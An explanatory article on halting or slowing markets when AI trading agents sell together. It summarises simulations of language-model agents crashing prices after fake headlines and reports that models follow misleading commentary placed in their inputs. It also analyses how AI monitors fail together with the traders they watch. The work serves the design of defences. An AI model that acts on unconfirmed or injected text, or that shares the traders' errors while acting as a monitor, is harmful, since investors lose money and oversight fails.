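Once a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide what to stop. The options range from freezing a single trading agent to halting every linked market. Wider halts affect more people who had nothing to do with the problem.

| What stops | Who can stop it | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its owner or broker | A faulty or hijacked agent | No help when many working agents sell together |
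| One firm | The firm, its broker or an exchange | A mistaken order or runaway software | The firm's buy orders disappear too |
| One stock or contract | The exchange that lists it | Disorderly trading from many sources | Selling may move to related securities |
| One venue | Its operator | A fault in the venue's own systems | Trading continues elsewhere |
| All linked markets | Exchanges that share a rule | A fall that is spreading | Nobody can sell to raise cash |

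An exchange could also stop all AI agents while everyone else keeps trading. It would need to know which orders come from agents, and a broker is more likely to know that than an exchange.

### What brokers and trading firms must already do

In the United States, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to block orders that exceed the credit or capital limits it has set for each customer and for itself. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. A broker may hand some legal-compliance checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it must keep control of the financial limits. It must review all these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

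The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires the firm that runs a trading algorithm to set price collars (limits on how far an order's price may stray) and caps on the value, volume and number of orders. The firm must also count how often a strategy executes. After a set number of repeats, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on. In exceptional circumstances, the firm can override a block on a specific trade if its risk managers verify the order and a named person authorises it.

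While an algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor it. The firm's systems must produce alerts within five seconds, including when one of its algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. Even an alert that seems quick to a person can come too late in a crash, since much of the final drop in E-Mini futures in 2010 took half a second.

RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. This is harder than cancelling its orders, because a market maker's kill switch removes buy orders that other traders may be relying on and leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought. Firms must therefore plan how to manage the remaining positions, and must test the plan every year.

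If a firm fails to act, the venue can suspend its access. The EU rules for venues, which the FCA publishes in their UK form, require each venue to have a policy for doing so. National supervisors had diverged in how they supervised firms' pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing, so ESMA (2026) issued a briefing in February to align them. The briefing also touches on AI.

These duties work well against one firm's mistake but much less well against many customers selling at once. If 400 customers' agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, every order can pass every check.

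### Three language models and a fake headline

The most detailed test of that situation is a preprint, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) trade, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents trade the same way.

Each model saw 108 market descriptions and answered each one three times. It always held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. The descriptions combined three stocks with nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The position was either new or down 3%. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the company was under SEC investigation.

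DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

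Real hoaxes had similar effects. All three models sold every time they were shown a version of the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the technology company Emulex within 16 minutes in 2000. When shown the false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, Luna mostly held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had probably remembered the hoax from its training data, so a test that uses famous hoaxes can make a model look more careful than it is.

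### How the simulated market works

The market trades one asset for an hour. Its true value is always $100, so any lower price is a mistake that the market should correct. Every second, the price changes according to

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. It can rise fivefold when the market is volatile. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate for every dollar it is above.

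We can use these numbers to estimate how far the price will fall. If other traders sell 200 shares a second, value traders absorb the sales once the price is $2.50 too low (200/80 = 2.5). The speed of selling therefore matters more than the total amount.

Between 0 and 800 agents trade in this market, each with 300 shares. Each agent makes a decision every 240 seconds, at a different moment from the others. Wang and Saxena measured this 240-second delay in TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system. The simulation uses the probabilities measured earlier instead of querying a language model for each decision. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order. The researchers ran each setting 50 times with different random numbers.

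They tested three shocks, all of which begin ten minutes into the hour:

- A fake headline about an SEC investigation, which lowers the price by only 0.1% if no agents are present.
- A large sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers it by 2.6%.
- An outside crash like the one in 2010, in which someone sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and the price falls 9.2%.

### What the agents did to the price

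The fake headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it did so in every run, whichever model the agents followed. With 400 agents, the average fall was about 9.6%.

Those 400 agents own 120,000 shares, as many as in the large sale that the market absorbed with a 2.6% fall. But they sell within four minutes instead of ten, at up to 500 shares a second. By the estimate above, that should lower the price by about $6.25. The simulated fall was deeper, probably because the sales arrive in uneven bursts and each one moves the price further once the market is volatile.

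Agents can make a fall worse without an attacker. DeepSeek agents sold into the outside crash, and 400 of them deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%. 400 Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect because they do not sell on price changes alone.

Wang and Saxena then tested several controls. One required a second source before an agent could act on news. Another capped each agent's position and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A third froze all the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within a minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. They also added the US price bands and pauses (LULD).

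The table gives the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents, in percent.

| Control | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| LULD | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Second source required | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Position cap and loss limit | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Freeze of agents' orders | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

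LULD did not pause trading in any of the 300 headline runs (50 for each of the three models, with 200 and with 400 agents). The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. The band still blocked some of the lowest prices, which is presumably why the fall was 8.2% instead of 9.6%. In the outside crash, LULD paused trading about twice per run but did not stop the agents from making the crash worse.

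Requiring a second source worked perfectly against the headline, but it did nothing about price shocks because the agents were then reacting to prices. The check also depends on the second source being independent. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what happens to the agent's shares. The limit in the table stops an agent from trading and leaves it with its shares. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss, which sells the position when the loss reaches 3%. In 400 of 450 runs the price then fell by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. In the outside crash, all 150 runs collapsed even with the freeze added, because the stop-loss sales bypassed it. A stop-loss may protect a single investor, but it can cause a market collapse when many similar agents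 use one.

### Why the freeze did better than LULD

The freeze had two advantages over LULD. It stopped only the agents, so value traders could keep buying while the selling paused, and its trigger was far more sensitive.

That trigger was a fall within a minute of more than three standard deviations, measured against price movements in a calm market. The random noise is one cent a second, which gives a standard deviation of about 8 cents over a minute. Three standard deviations is therefore about 23 cents, though probably less in practice because value traders dampen the noise. The freeze begins after a fall of roughly 0.2%, while the LULD band is 5% wide. An exchange that stopped everyone's trading after a 0.2% fall would halt very often.

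Even for agents alone, the freeze causes many false halts. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it triggered an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. With 400 Gemini agents, it triggered 2.4 times per hour, because they trade more and two of their sales close together can move the price by 24 cents. If those rates held for a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day, the DeepSeek agents would be unable to trade for about 39 minutes and the Gemini agents for more than two and a half hours.

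Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the loss limits, this looser freeze still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. The trade-off is better than in the previous section's invented exchange, partly because a false halt here stops only the agents.

To test whether a freeze hurts investors when the bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price settled at almost exactly the new value. This supports freezing agents that would otherwise sell at the bottom, though a freeze would still harm an investor who urgently needs cash.

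### How far to trust the experiment

The main crash result held under most of the changes the researchers made. When they mixed the three models, varied the agents' positions, or halved or doubled the price impact of each trade, the market with 400 agents still crashed every time. In another check, they replaced the simulation's measured probabilities with decisions made by Luna in 10,003 separate calls, responding to prices that its own agents had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

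When each agent had its own decision cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Real agents don't share a cycle, so this version is more realistic, and the 100% figure is best treated as a worst case.

Market size also matters. The simulated asset resembles a thinly traded stock, and in a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to make every run crash. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison requires all 1,500 to hold the same stock and follow the same model, which is a demanding condition.

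The most favourable assumption is that the buyers, the value traders, always know the true value, never run out of money and never leave. In 2010 many market makers switched off their systems and left. Halving the number of value traders in the simulation doubled the outside crash to 18.4% even without agents, and the freeze could not reduce it below that. The freeze removes only the agents' contribution to a crash, so a market would still need ordinary circuit breakers.

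The experiment is also weak evidence for a learned monitor, and is more useful for deciding what to stop than how to detect trouble. The freeze was a fixed rule that compared the price with a number, and it worked because it was fast and ran outside the language models. A better detector might reduce the false halts, but Wang and Saxena did not test one.

A broker could apply such a freeze to its own customers without waiting for the exchanges. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model. However, none of the seven with published code can send an order by itself, so anyone who used one in the US market would have to connect it to a broker. The broker already has exclusive control of the financial checks on its customers' orders.

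### Blocking bad prices or pausing the stock

If the selling comes from many brokers, the exchange may have to act on the stock itself. It can block trades beyond a price limit while letting others continue, or it can pause all trading in the stock. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) compares the two in a simulation with 1,000 artificial traders.

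The traders take turns placing orders for one share, based on the stock's true value, recent price trends and random noise. For part of the simulation, 15% of their orders become mistaken orders to sell at the best available price. Some traders also start selling once the price has fallen far enough. Without intervention, the price falls by about 20%.

The price limit and the circuit breaker both compare the current price with the price a certain number of steps earlier. The price limit raises any order below the lowest permitted price to that price. The circuit breaker stops all orders and cancellations for a while when the price reaches the same level.

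| Permitted fall | Steps looked back | Deepest fall with price limit | Deepest fall with circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 20.5% | 20.4% |

With the settings in the last row, neither control helped, because the price fell too slowly to trigger them. A control of this kind works only if

permitted fall / look-back time < speed of the price fall

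This is the general form of the weakness that lets a slow decline escape the US price bands.

In the first row, the price limit did worse because sell orders pile up at the lowest permitted price, and the traders in the simulation leave them there for 10,000 steps. If the limit moves down before those orders expire, new ones pile up at a lower price. Buyers then have to work through several layers of sell orders before the price can rise. When Mizuta and Yagi made the exchange cancel orders that were too low instead of moving them, the price limit worked about as well as the circuit breaker.

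The simulation's design also favored the circuit breaker. The period of mistaken orders continues while trading is paused, so some of those orders never reach the market. This is realistic for a software fault that an engineer can fix during the pause, but less so for false news that takes longer than the pause to correct. Mizuta and Yagi limit their conclusion to mistaken orders in individual stocks.

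LULD combines the two methods and pauses trading only if the band is not enough. This sequence seems sensible because most Limit States end without a pause. During the pause, the exchange should let traders cancel their orders, so that old sell orders don't push the price down when trading resumes.

### Slowing trading instead of stopping it

A halt is a severe response to an uncertain alarm. After the 2010 crash, Bethel, Leinweber and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested slowing trading instead. In *Federal Market Information Technology in the Post–Flash Crash Era* (2012), they compared this to the yellow light in motor racing, which makes drivers slow down without ending the race.

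They proposed two warning signals. One was VPIN, the disputed measure of imbalance between buying and selling. The other was based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each exchange's share of trading. The index is 1 if one exchange handles all the trading and 0.1 if ten exchanges have equal shares. A low value means that trading is fragmented, so buyers and sellers may find it harder to meet. Both signals were strong before the crash of 6 May 2010, but one known crash is little evidence of how often they would give false alarms.

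WatersTechnology's *Brownouts Over Blackouts* expressed doubt that regulators would replace circuit breakers with a model that slows trading, since they had already invested so much in circuit breakers. But an exchange could use both, slowing trading at a low alarm level and halting it at a higher one.

The cost rule from the previous section can be extended to find both levels. Suppose a false halt costs 1 unit and a crash costs 50. A halt prevents half of the loss from a crash. Slowing trading prevents only a fifth of it, but costs 0.1 units when the alarm is false. If q is the probability of a crash, the expected gains are

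gain from a halt = 25q − (1 − q)

gain from slowing = 10q − 0.1(1 − q)

Slowing trading is worthwhile when q is above about 1%, and halting it is better above about 5.7%. These numbers are invented, but weaker evidence is usually enough to justify a less expensive response. If slowing costs nearly as much as halting, the middle stage is useless.

An exchange could slow trading by delaying every order by the same amount, limiting how many orders each firm may send, or replacing continuous trading with an auction every few seconds. The length of a delay must suit the speed of the traders causing the trouble. A half-second delay would transform trading between high-frequency firms but would have almost no effect on agents that take four minutes to decide.

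Wang and Saxena's simulation gives some indirect support for limiting the speed of sales. With 200 agents, the headline crashed the market in about 90% of runs when each agent sold in a single order, but did not crash it when agents split their sales into four orders spread over one decision cycle. But with 400 agents, the market crashed every time even with split orders.

Having 400 DeepSeek agents decide every 60 seconds instead of every 240 made the outside crash much worse, deepening it to 35.9%. Limiting how often agents may trade could therefore become more useful as language models get faster.

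A speed limit that also slows buyers may backfire. Market makers protect themselves by cancelling old orders quickly, and they may stop posting orders if they can't. An exchange could exempt cancellations from the delay, or slow only orders that would trade immediately against waiting ones.

### When a linked market keeps trading

The same risk often trades in several markets. An investor who wants to reduce exposure to US stocks can sell shares, an index fund or E-Mini futures. If trading stops in only one of these, sellers can move to another. Market makers there may then withdraw because they can no longer hedge in the halted market, and nobody can use the halted market's prices to judge what a fund or future is worth.

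*The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (2014) suggests a further danger, that halting futures trading could increase volatility. In its model, the time a signal takes to travel between exchanges limits how fast their prices can react to each other, and so limits volatility. Futures trade near Chicago, more than 1,000 km from the share exchanges in New Jersey, which are at most 56 km apart. If futures stopped and trading moved to New Jersey, traders could respond to one another within 0.3 milliseconds, and the model predicts much higher volatility. The paper concludes that futures and share markets may need coordinated limits.

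This theoretical result assumes that trading moves to other markets when one market stops. London's halts showed that it doesn't always move, perhaps because everybody relied on London's price. A halt in a security's main market is therefore more likely to stop trading elsewhere than a halt in a smaller market.

A learned trigger makes it harder for markets to coordinate halts. Any exchange can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen by 7%, but it can't check another exchange's model. It would have to trust the other exchange's message, and a false alarm in one market would then stop all the others. The markets could reduce this risk by responding in stages. If a model halts futures trading, for example, the share exchanges could slow trading or tighten their price bands, and halt only if their own data also show trouble.

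Halting a single venue makes sense mainly when the fault is in that venue, such as a broken data feed. If the problem is heavy selling, traders can usually send their orders to another venue.

### How a reopening auction works

Trading in a stock usually restarts with an auction. The exchange collects orders during the pause and then chooses the price at which the most shares can trade. Everyone who trades in the auction gets that price, so a large sell order can't use up the waiting bids one by one.

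Suppose sellers offer 600 shares at any price, another 300 at $24.20 or more, and another 300 at $24.50 or more. Buyers want 400 shares at up to $24.60, another 500 at up to $24.20, and another 600 at up to $23.50. At $24.20, there are 900 shares to sell and 900 to buy. No other price allows as many shares to trade, so the stock reopens at $24.20.

If the 500 shares at $24.20 were a market maker's order and the firm stays out, the best the exchange can do is match 600 shares at $23.50. The stock reopens almost 3% lower because one buyer was missing. A wide gap like this can trigger another pause, as happened repeatedly to some funds in August 2015.

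The exchange can publish the likely auction price and the surplus of buy or sell orders while trading is paused, so that buyers know where they are needed. It can also delay the auction if the price would be too far from the last price. Each delay gives buyers more time but also lengthens the period when investors can't trade.

Reopening tends to be most volatile after the halts that matter most. In Shanghai, Xu and colleagues found that price movements peaked much higher around halts that followed abnormal trading than around routine halts for shareholders' meetings. This is partly because the stocks with abnormal trading were already volatile. Still, a designer who tests reopening mainly on routine halts will get overly optimistic results.

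### Deciding when to restart

The simplest rule is to restart after a fixed time, as in the US. Everyone can plan for it, but five minutes may be too short to correct a false headline and unnecessarily long for a mistyped order.

A halt cuts off much of the data behind a learned monitor's alarm score, so a fall in the score is a poor condition for restarting trading. VPIN, for example, changes only when shares trade, so a market that waited for it to fall would never reopen. A restart rule needs information that is still available during a halt, such as the orders arriving for the auction, the prices of related securities or confirmation that a faulty system is off. It should also limit how long the halt can last, in case the monitor has failed.

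When a group of AI agents restarts, all of them may try to sell at once. Orders from before the halt should not stay queued. The agents' owners or brokers can cancel these orders and make each agent decide again using current prices and any correction to the news. RTS 6 requires a person to re-enable a strategy that has hit its execution limit, but no one can review thousands of retail accounts individually within a few minutes.

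Brokers could instead let the agents back gradually. In Wang and Saxena's market, value traders absorb 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount. If 400 agents still wanted to sell their 120,000 shares, releasing the orders over four minutes would lower the price by more than $6. To keep the fall to about $1, the brokers would have to spread the sales over 25 minutes. They would also need a fair way to decide whose agent goes first.

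## Keeping the monitor from failing together with the traders

An AI monitor that uses the same data as the trading agents, or a similar model, risks making the same mistakes. It would then fail when the traders are wrong, which is when the exchange most needs it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables both a system and its safeguard, as when water in a basement floods both a pump and its backup.

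### How one error defeats both

Suppose a false report claims that a drug company must withdraw its best-selling medicine.

1. The report appears on a news feed that supplies both the trading agents and the exchange's monitor.
2. The agents' language models treat the report as true, and the agents sell.
3. The price falls 4% in a few minutes and buy orders thin out, which raises the monitor's alarm score.
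4. Before halting trading, the monitor checks whether news explains the fall. Its own language model finds the same report, also treats it as true and classifies the fall as a justified response.
5. Trading continues until the company denies the report. By then many investors have sold too cheaply.

All the software worked as designed, but the news check turned the agents' mistake into a missed event.

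A corrupted feed can cause the opposite error. Suppose a fault at a data vendor cuts the reported number of buy orders by 80% in 200 stocks. Market makers' algorithms respond to the apparent loss of liquidity by withdrawing their own orders, and the monitor halts all 200 stocks. The halts were false because the buyers were still there when the alarm sounded. But the market makers' withdrawal soon makes the order book look as thin as the feed showed, so an investigator who checks it a minute later might count the alarm as a success.

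### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the trading agents, taken as a group, misjudge 5% of unusual situations, and the monitor also misjudges 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of situations, or one in 400. If the errors are correlated, the formula is

share of situations in which both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If ρ is 0.5, the share of situations in which both err is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6% (one in 38).

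| Correlation | Both err | Monitor's error rate when the agents err |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

The monitor is right 95% of the time in every row, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish the four rows. But at a correlation of 0.5, the monitor fails in more than half of the situations that the agents misjudge.

Lowering the correlation between the monitor's errors and the traders' errors can help more than improving the monitor's model. If the designers halve the monitor's error rate from 5% to 2.5% and the correlation stays at 0.5, the monitor and the traders both err in 1.8% of situations. If they leave the error rate at 5% but reduce the correlation to 0.2, both err in 1.2%. Accuracy and low correlation can conflict, because the most accurate model on the market may also be the one that most traders use.

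### Whether trading models err alike

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly language models trade by giving seven models the same 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views.

They then split each trade into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between price and value, so it pushes the price toward value. The residual is everything else, such as a reaction to the trend or to an analyst's opinion. A residual is not always a mistake, but if many models have the same one, they all push the price in the same direction.

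Among the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, the more capable the two models were, the more their residuals tended to correlate. This held on two general measures of capability, neither of which tests financial skill. Whether both models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

The trend is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent. A weak model that answers partly at random will also correlate poorly with every other model, which could produce some of the trend without any special agreement among the strong ones. The models ranged from a small version of Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the study doesn't cover the strongest models of autumn 2026.

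Correlated residuals limit the benefit of having many different models in a market. For N models,

variance of the average residual = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of a single model's residual and ρ is the average correlation. Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second, which Ross and colleagues call a floor. In their data σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. Averaging eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, while eight independent models would reduce it to 0.003.

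An exchange that averaged the scores of several monitors would face the same limit. If the monitors' errors correlated at 0.48, even a large number of them would be worth little more than two independent monitors. Wang and Saxena cite a worse case, in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

Models that agree can also make a market work better. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with AI agents and one asset, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each run combined copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, the average gap between price and true value (the tracking error) shrank as their share of the market's traders grew. All the agents bought when the asset was priced below its true value, so the price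 reached the new value sooner.

The researchers then added commentary to every agent's input. Mixed and inconsistent comments did no harm. But when eight comments in every round claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the tracking error grew with the share of AI agents. In a market with only AI agents, it was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

Every order from the agents pushed the price towards its true value when the comments were mixed. When the comments were misleading, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku's and 42% of Claude Sonnet's.

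The experiment is close to a worst case. The comments were unanimous and continued throughout the simulation, whereas real rumours usually meet some contradiction. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in their input.

Ross and colleagues measured only traders, so applying their results to monitors is an inference. The inference is most plausible for a monitor that uses a language model to interpret news, because that model would read the same text as the traders' models and would have had similar training. Ross and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agreement on wrong answers rose as models became more capable, making one AI a weaker check on another. Checking another AI is closer to a monitor's job than trading is.

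However, the agents in the simulated market behaved alike mainly because they all started with the same portfolio, and so ran out of cash or shares at similar times. A monitor has no portfolio, so this cause doesn't apply to it. If it reads only the order book, a false headline can't mislead it directly either.

### Experiments in which AI agents herd less than people

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that AI agents herd less than professional traders. They repeated an earlier experiment, using language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London.

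In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act one after another, and each sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Herding, in the strict sense used here, means ignoring one's own signal to follow the crowd.

The experiment has two versions. In the simple version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the uncertain version, the price adjusts more slowly, and following the crowd is sometimes profitable.

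| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple version: followed their signal | 46% | 61% |
| Simple version: made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Uncertain version: followed their signal | 51% | 97% |
| Uncertain version: made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

When AI agents did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd. But the four models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the simple version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed theirs less often than the professionals did, mostly because they declined to trade on one of the two possible signals.

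These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal and deliberately left out the risk that many traders rely on the same model. Their agents also avoided herding partly because they shared a mistake. In most decisions, they valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and ignored the information in earlier trades. In one session, agents bought at 15.52 after a bad signal because the price was below 30, although the last four traders had all sold.

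Agents in the uncertain version followed the crowd in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee's prompt included guidance on when this would be profitable. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so the low rate of herding seen without it may not hold in practice.

In another test, the researchers used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If Claude 3.5 had been both the trader and the monitor, the monitor would probably have misread the colors too and approved every mistake.

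### Learning by trial and error

The type of AI also affects whether agents act together. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares two types in a simulated run on a mutual fund. Thirty investors decide whether to redeem their shares for cash or stay. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who remain.

An investor's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Redeeming always pays 1, while staying in a moderately strong fund pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 investors do.

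Some of the AI investors learn the value of each action by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, using a simple method called Q-learning. The others are copies of a DeepSeek language model that reason from a written description of the fund.

| Conditions | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| All know how strong the fund is | All switch from redeeming to staying at the same point | Split when the best choice depends on the others |
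| The fund may also default | Nearly all redeem, even if the fund is strong | Almost no change |
| Each has slightly different information about its strength | Some redeem and some stay | Close to the economic theory's prediction |

The Q-learning investors redeem too often because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect. A default wipes out everyone who stayed, so the estimated value of staying drops. The investors then stay less often and get fewer chances to learn that staying usually pays.

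A monitor trained by trial and error could develop the same bias. After missing a few costly crashes, it might halt trading too readily, and each halt would prevent anyone from seeing whether the market would have recovered without it. This too is an inference, because Anand and colleagues did not test a monitor.

The language models split even though they all received the same prompt, but only where the problem had no clear answer. In Wang and Saxena's fake-headline test, two of the three models sold every time. Correlation therefore depends on the situation as well as the models, and it may be highest when false information points clearly in one direction. If correlation is measured on ordinary trading days, a monitor could look far more independent than it would be during a hoax.

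The Bank of England simulations that Breeden described appear to be part of BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market to learn what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was under way at its last update on 4 June 2026, and its page gives no results. It studies portfolio allocation, so it may reveal little about crashes that last minutes, or about monitors.

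The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered the risk again in its November assessment of how markets might react when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In their survey, Xia and colleagues call simultaneous exits by similar agents "mechanistically plausible", which is fair while most of the evidence comes from simulations.

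### Using a different model

The obvious remedy is to build the monitor on a different family of models from the ones traders use. Ross and colleagues divide the variance of the residuals into a part that comes from the model family (F), a part that comes from shared inputs and circumstances (S) and a part specific to each agent (A). Then

correlation within a family = (F + S) / (F + S + A)

correlation between families = S / (F + S + A)

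Suppose F is 0.3, S is 0.2 and A is 0.5. The correlation is then 0.5 within a family and 0.2 between families. If the monitor's errors followed the same pattern, using a monitor from a different family than the traders would cut the rate of joint failure from 2.6% to 1.2%.

But this calculation assumes that the habits of different families are unrelated. In the experiment with seven models, using different companies brought no significant benefit, so the real improvement could be much smaller. In the colour test, even two versions from one company behaved very differently. The exchange has to measure independence, because the supplier's name is a poor guide to it.

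To check whether the monitor fails when the traders' models do, the exchange could collect inputs that mislead those models, such as invented headlines and mislabelled data, and test the monitor on those alone. If the monitor errs in 20 of 100 such cases, its true error rate on them is probably between 13% and 29%. The exchange would have to repeat the test whenever traders or developers changed models.

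A different type of model may help more than a different supplier. A random forest trained on order-book data cannot interpret headlines, so a false one cannot lead it to treat a fall in prices as justified. It would still react to the sales that follow.

Using several monitors creates another risk if they can see each other's scores. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a "conformity bias" in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Each monitor should record its score before receiving the others' scores.

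### Using different data

Using a different model helps little if it reads the same false report. Varying the inputs can reduce S, the part of the correlation that remains between model families. The ECB experiment partly supports this, since small differences in information stopped the Q-learning investors from all redeeming together.

The sources must be independent at their origin. Two news services that repeat one press release are one source, as are two data vendors that resell the same exchange feed. For prices and orders, the monitor could compare a direct feed from the exchange with one that travels through separate equipment.

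A monitor that ignored news would be protected from hoaxes, but it would halt trading more often when bad news is true. A compromise is to let unconfirmed news raise the alarm score but never lower it. Only a confirmed source, such as the company's official filing, could justify letting a large fall continue. This would cause some false halts while the exchange waits for confirmation.

Shared risk models can cause trouble even when all the news is accurate. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) studies this among retail investors whose savings are managed by agents that use the same market data and risk models. The agents' sales lower prices, and the lower prices feed into the next risk check, which can trigger more sales. A monitor that used the same measure of risk could class each round of selling as a sensible response to the last.

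If thousands of accounts hold the same stock and are close to the same loss limit, a small fall in its price could make them all sell at once. Data on positions could reveal this danger before the selling begins, though not whether the reason for the selling is true. Ordinary traders can't see each other's positions, and a false headline can't change those positions. The exchange would have to get the data from brokers.

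### Links between the authorities' AI and the firms' AI

Danielsson and Uthemann want to give authorities a more direct view of how trading systems would react. Their case starts from a model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), in which investors must decide whether to run, for example by selling, or stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the market's level of resilience.

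Staying costs c and pays b if no crisis occurs, while running pays nothing. AI investors always manage to get out, but human investors who try to run succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of AI investors, a crisis occurs when resilience is below

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is then 0.30 when all investors are human, 0.40 when half are AI and 0.50 when all are AI. A market with a resilience of 0.35 would be safe with only human investors but would suffer a crisis once half were AI. Faster exits give every investor a stronger incentive to leave early, even if the market itself is unchanged.

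In the same model, better private information makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. Common information can also make both calm and crisis possible under the same conditions, so a small false report might start a run. The model shows what follows if AI agents are faster and rely on similar information, but it does not measure how similar their information is.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose that authorities develop their own AI and connect it to the systems of the firms they regulate. The authority's AI would query each firm's system about how it would react to a shock or a new policy. Firms would not have to share the underlying data. The authority would combine the responses, estimate their effect on the market and send a new round of queries. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise by slower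 means, but linking the systems would make more rounds possible.

The proposal covers financial crises in general, but an exchange or regulator could adapt it to trading halts. It might send each firm's system a query describing a 4% fall, an invented headline and a ten-minute halt, and ask how many shares the system would sell before and after the halt. If the answers from 20 firms totaled 2 million shares, the exchange or regulator could estimate the resulting price and include it in the next query. It could also send the same headline to the monitor to see whether the monitor errs when the traders' systems do.

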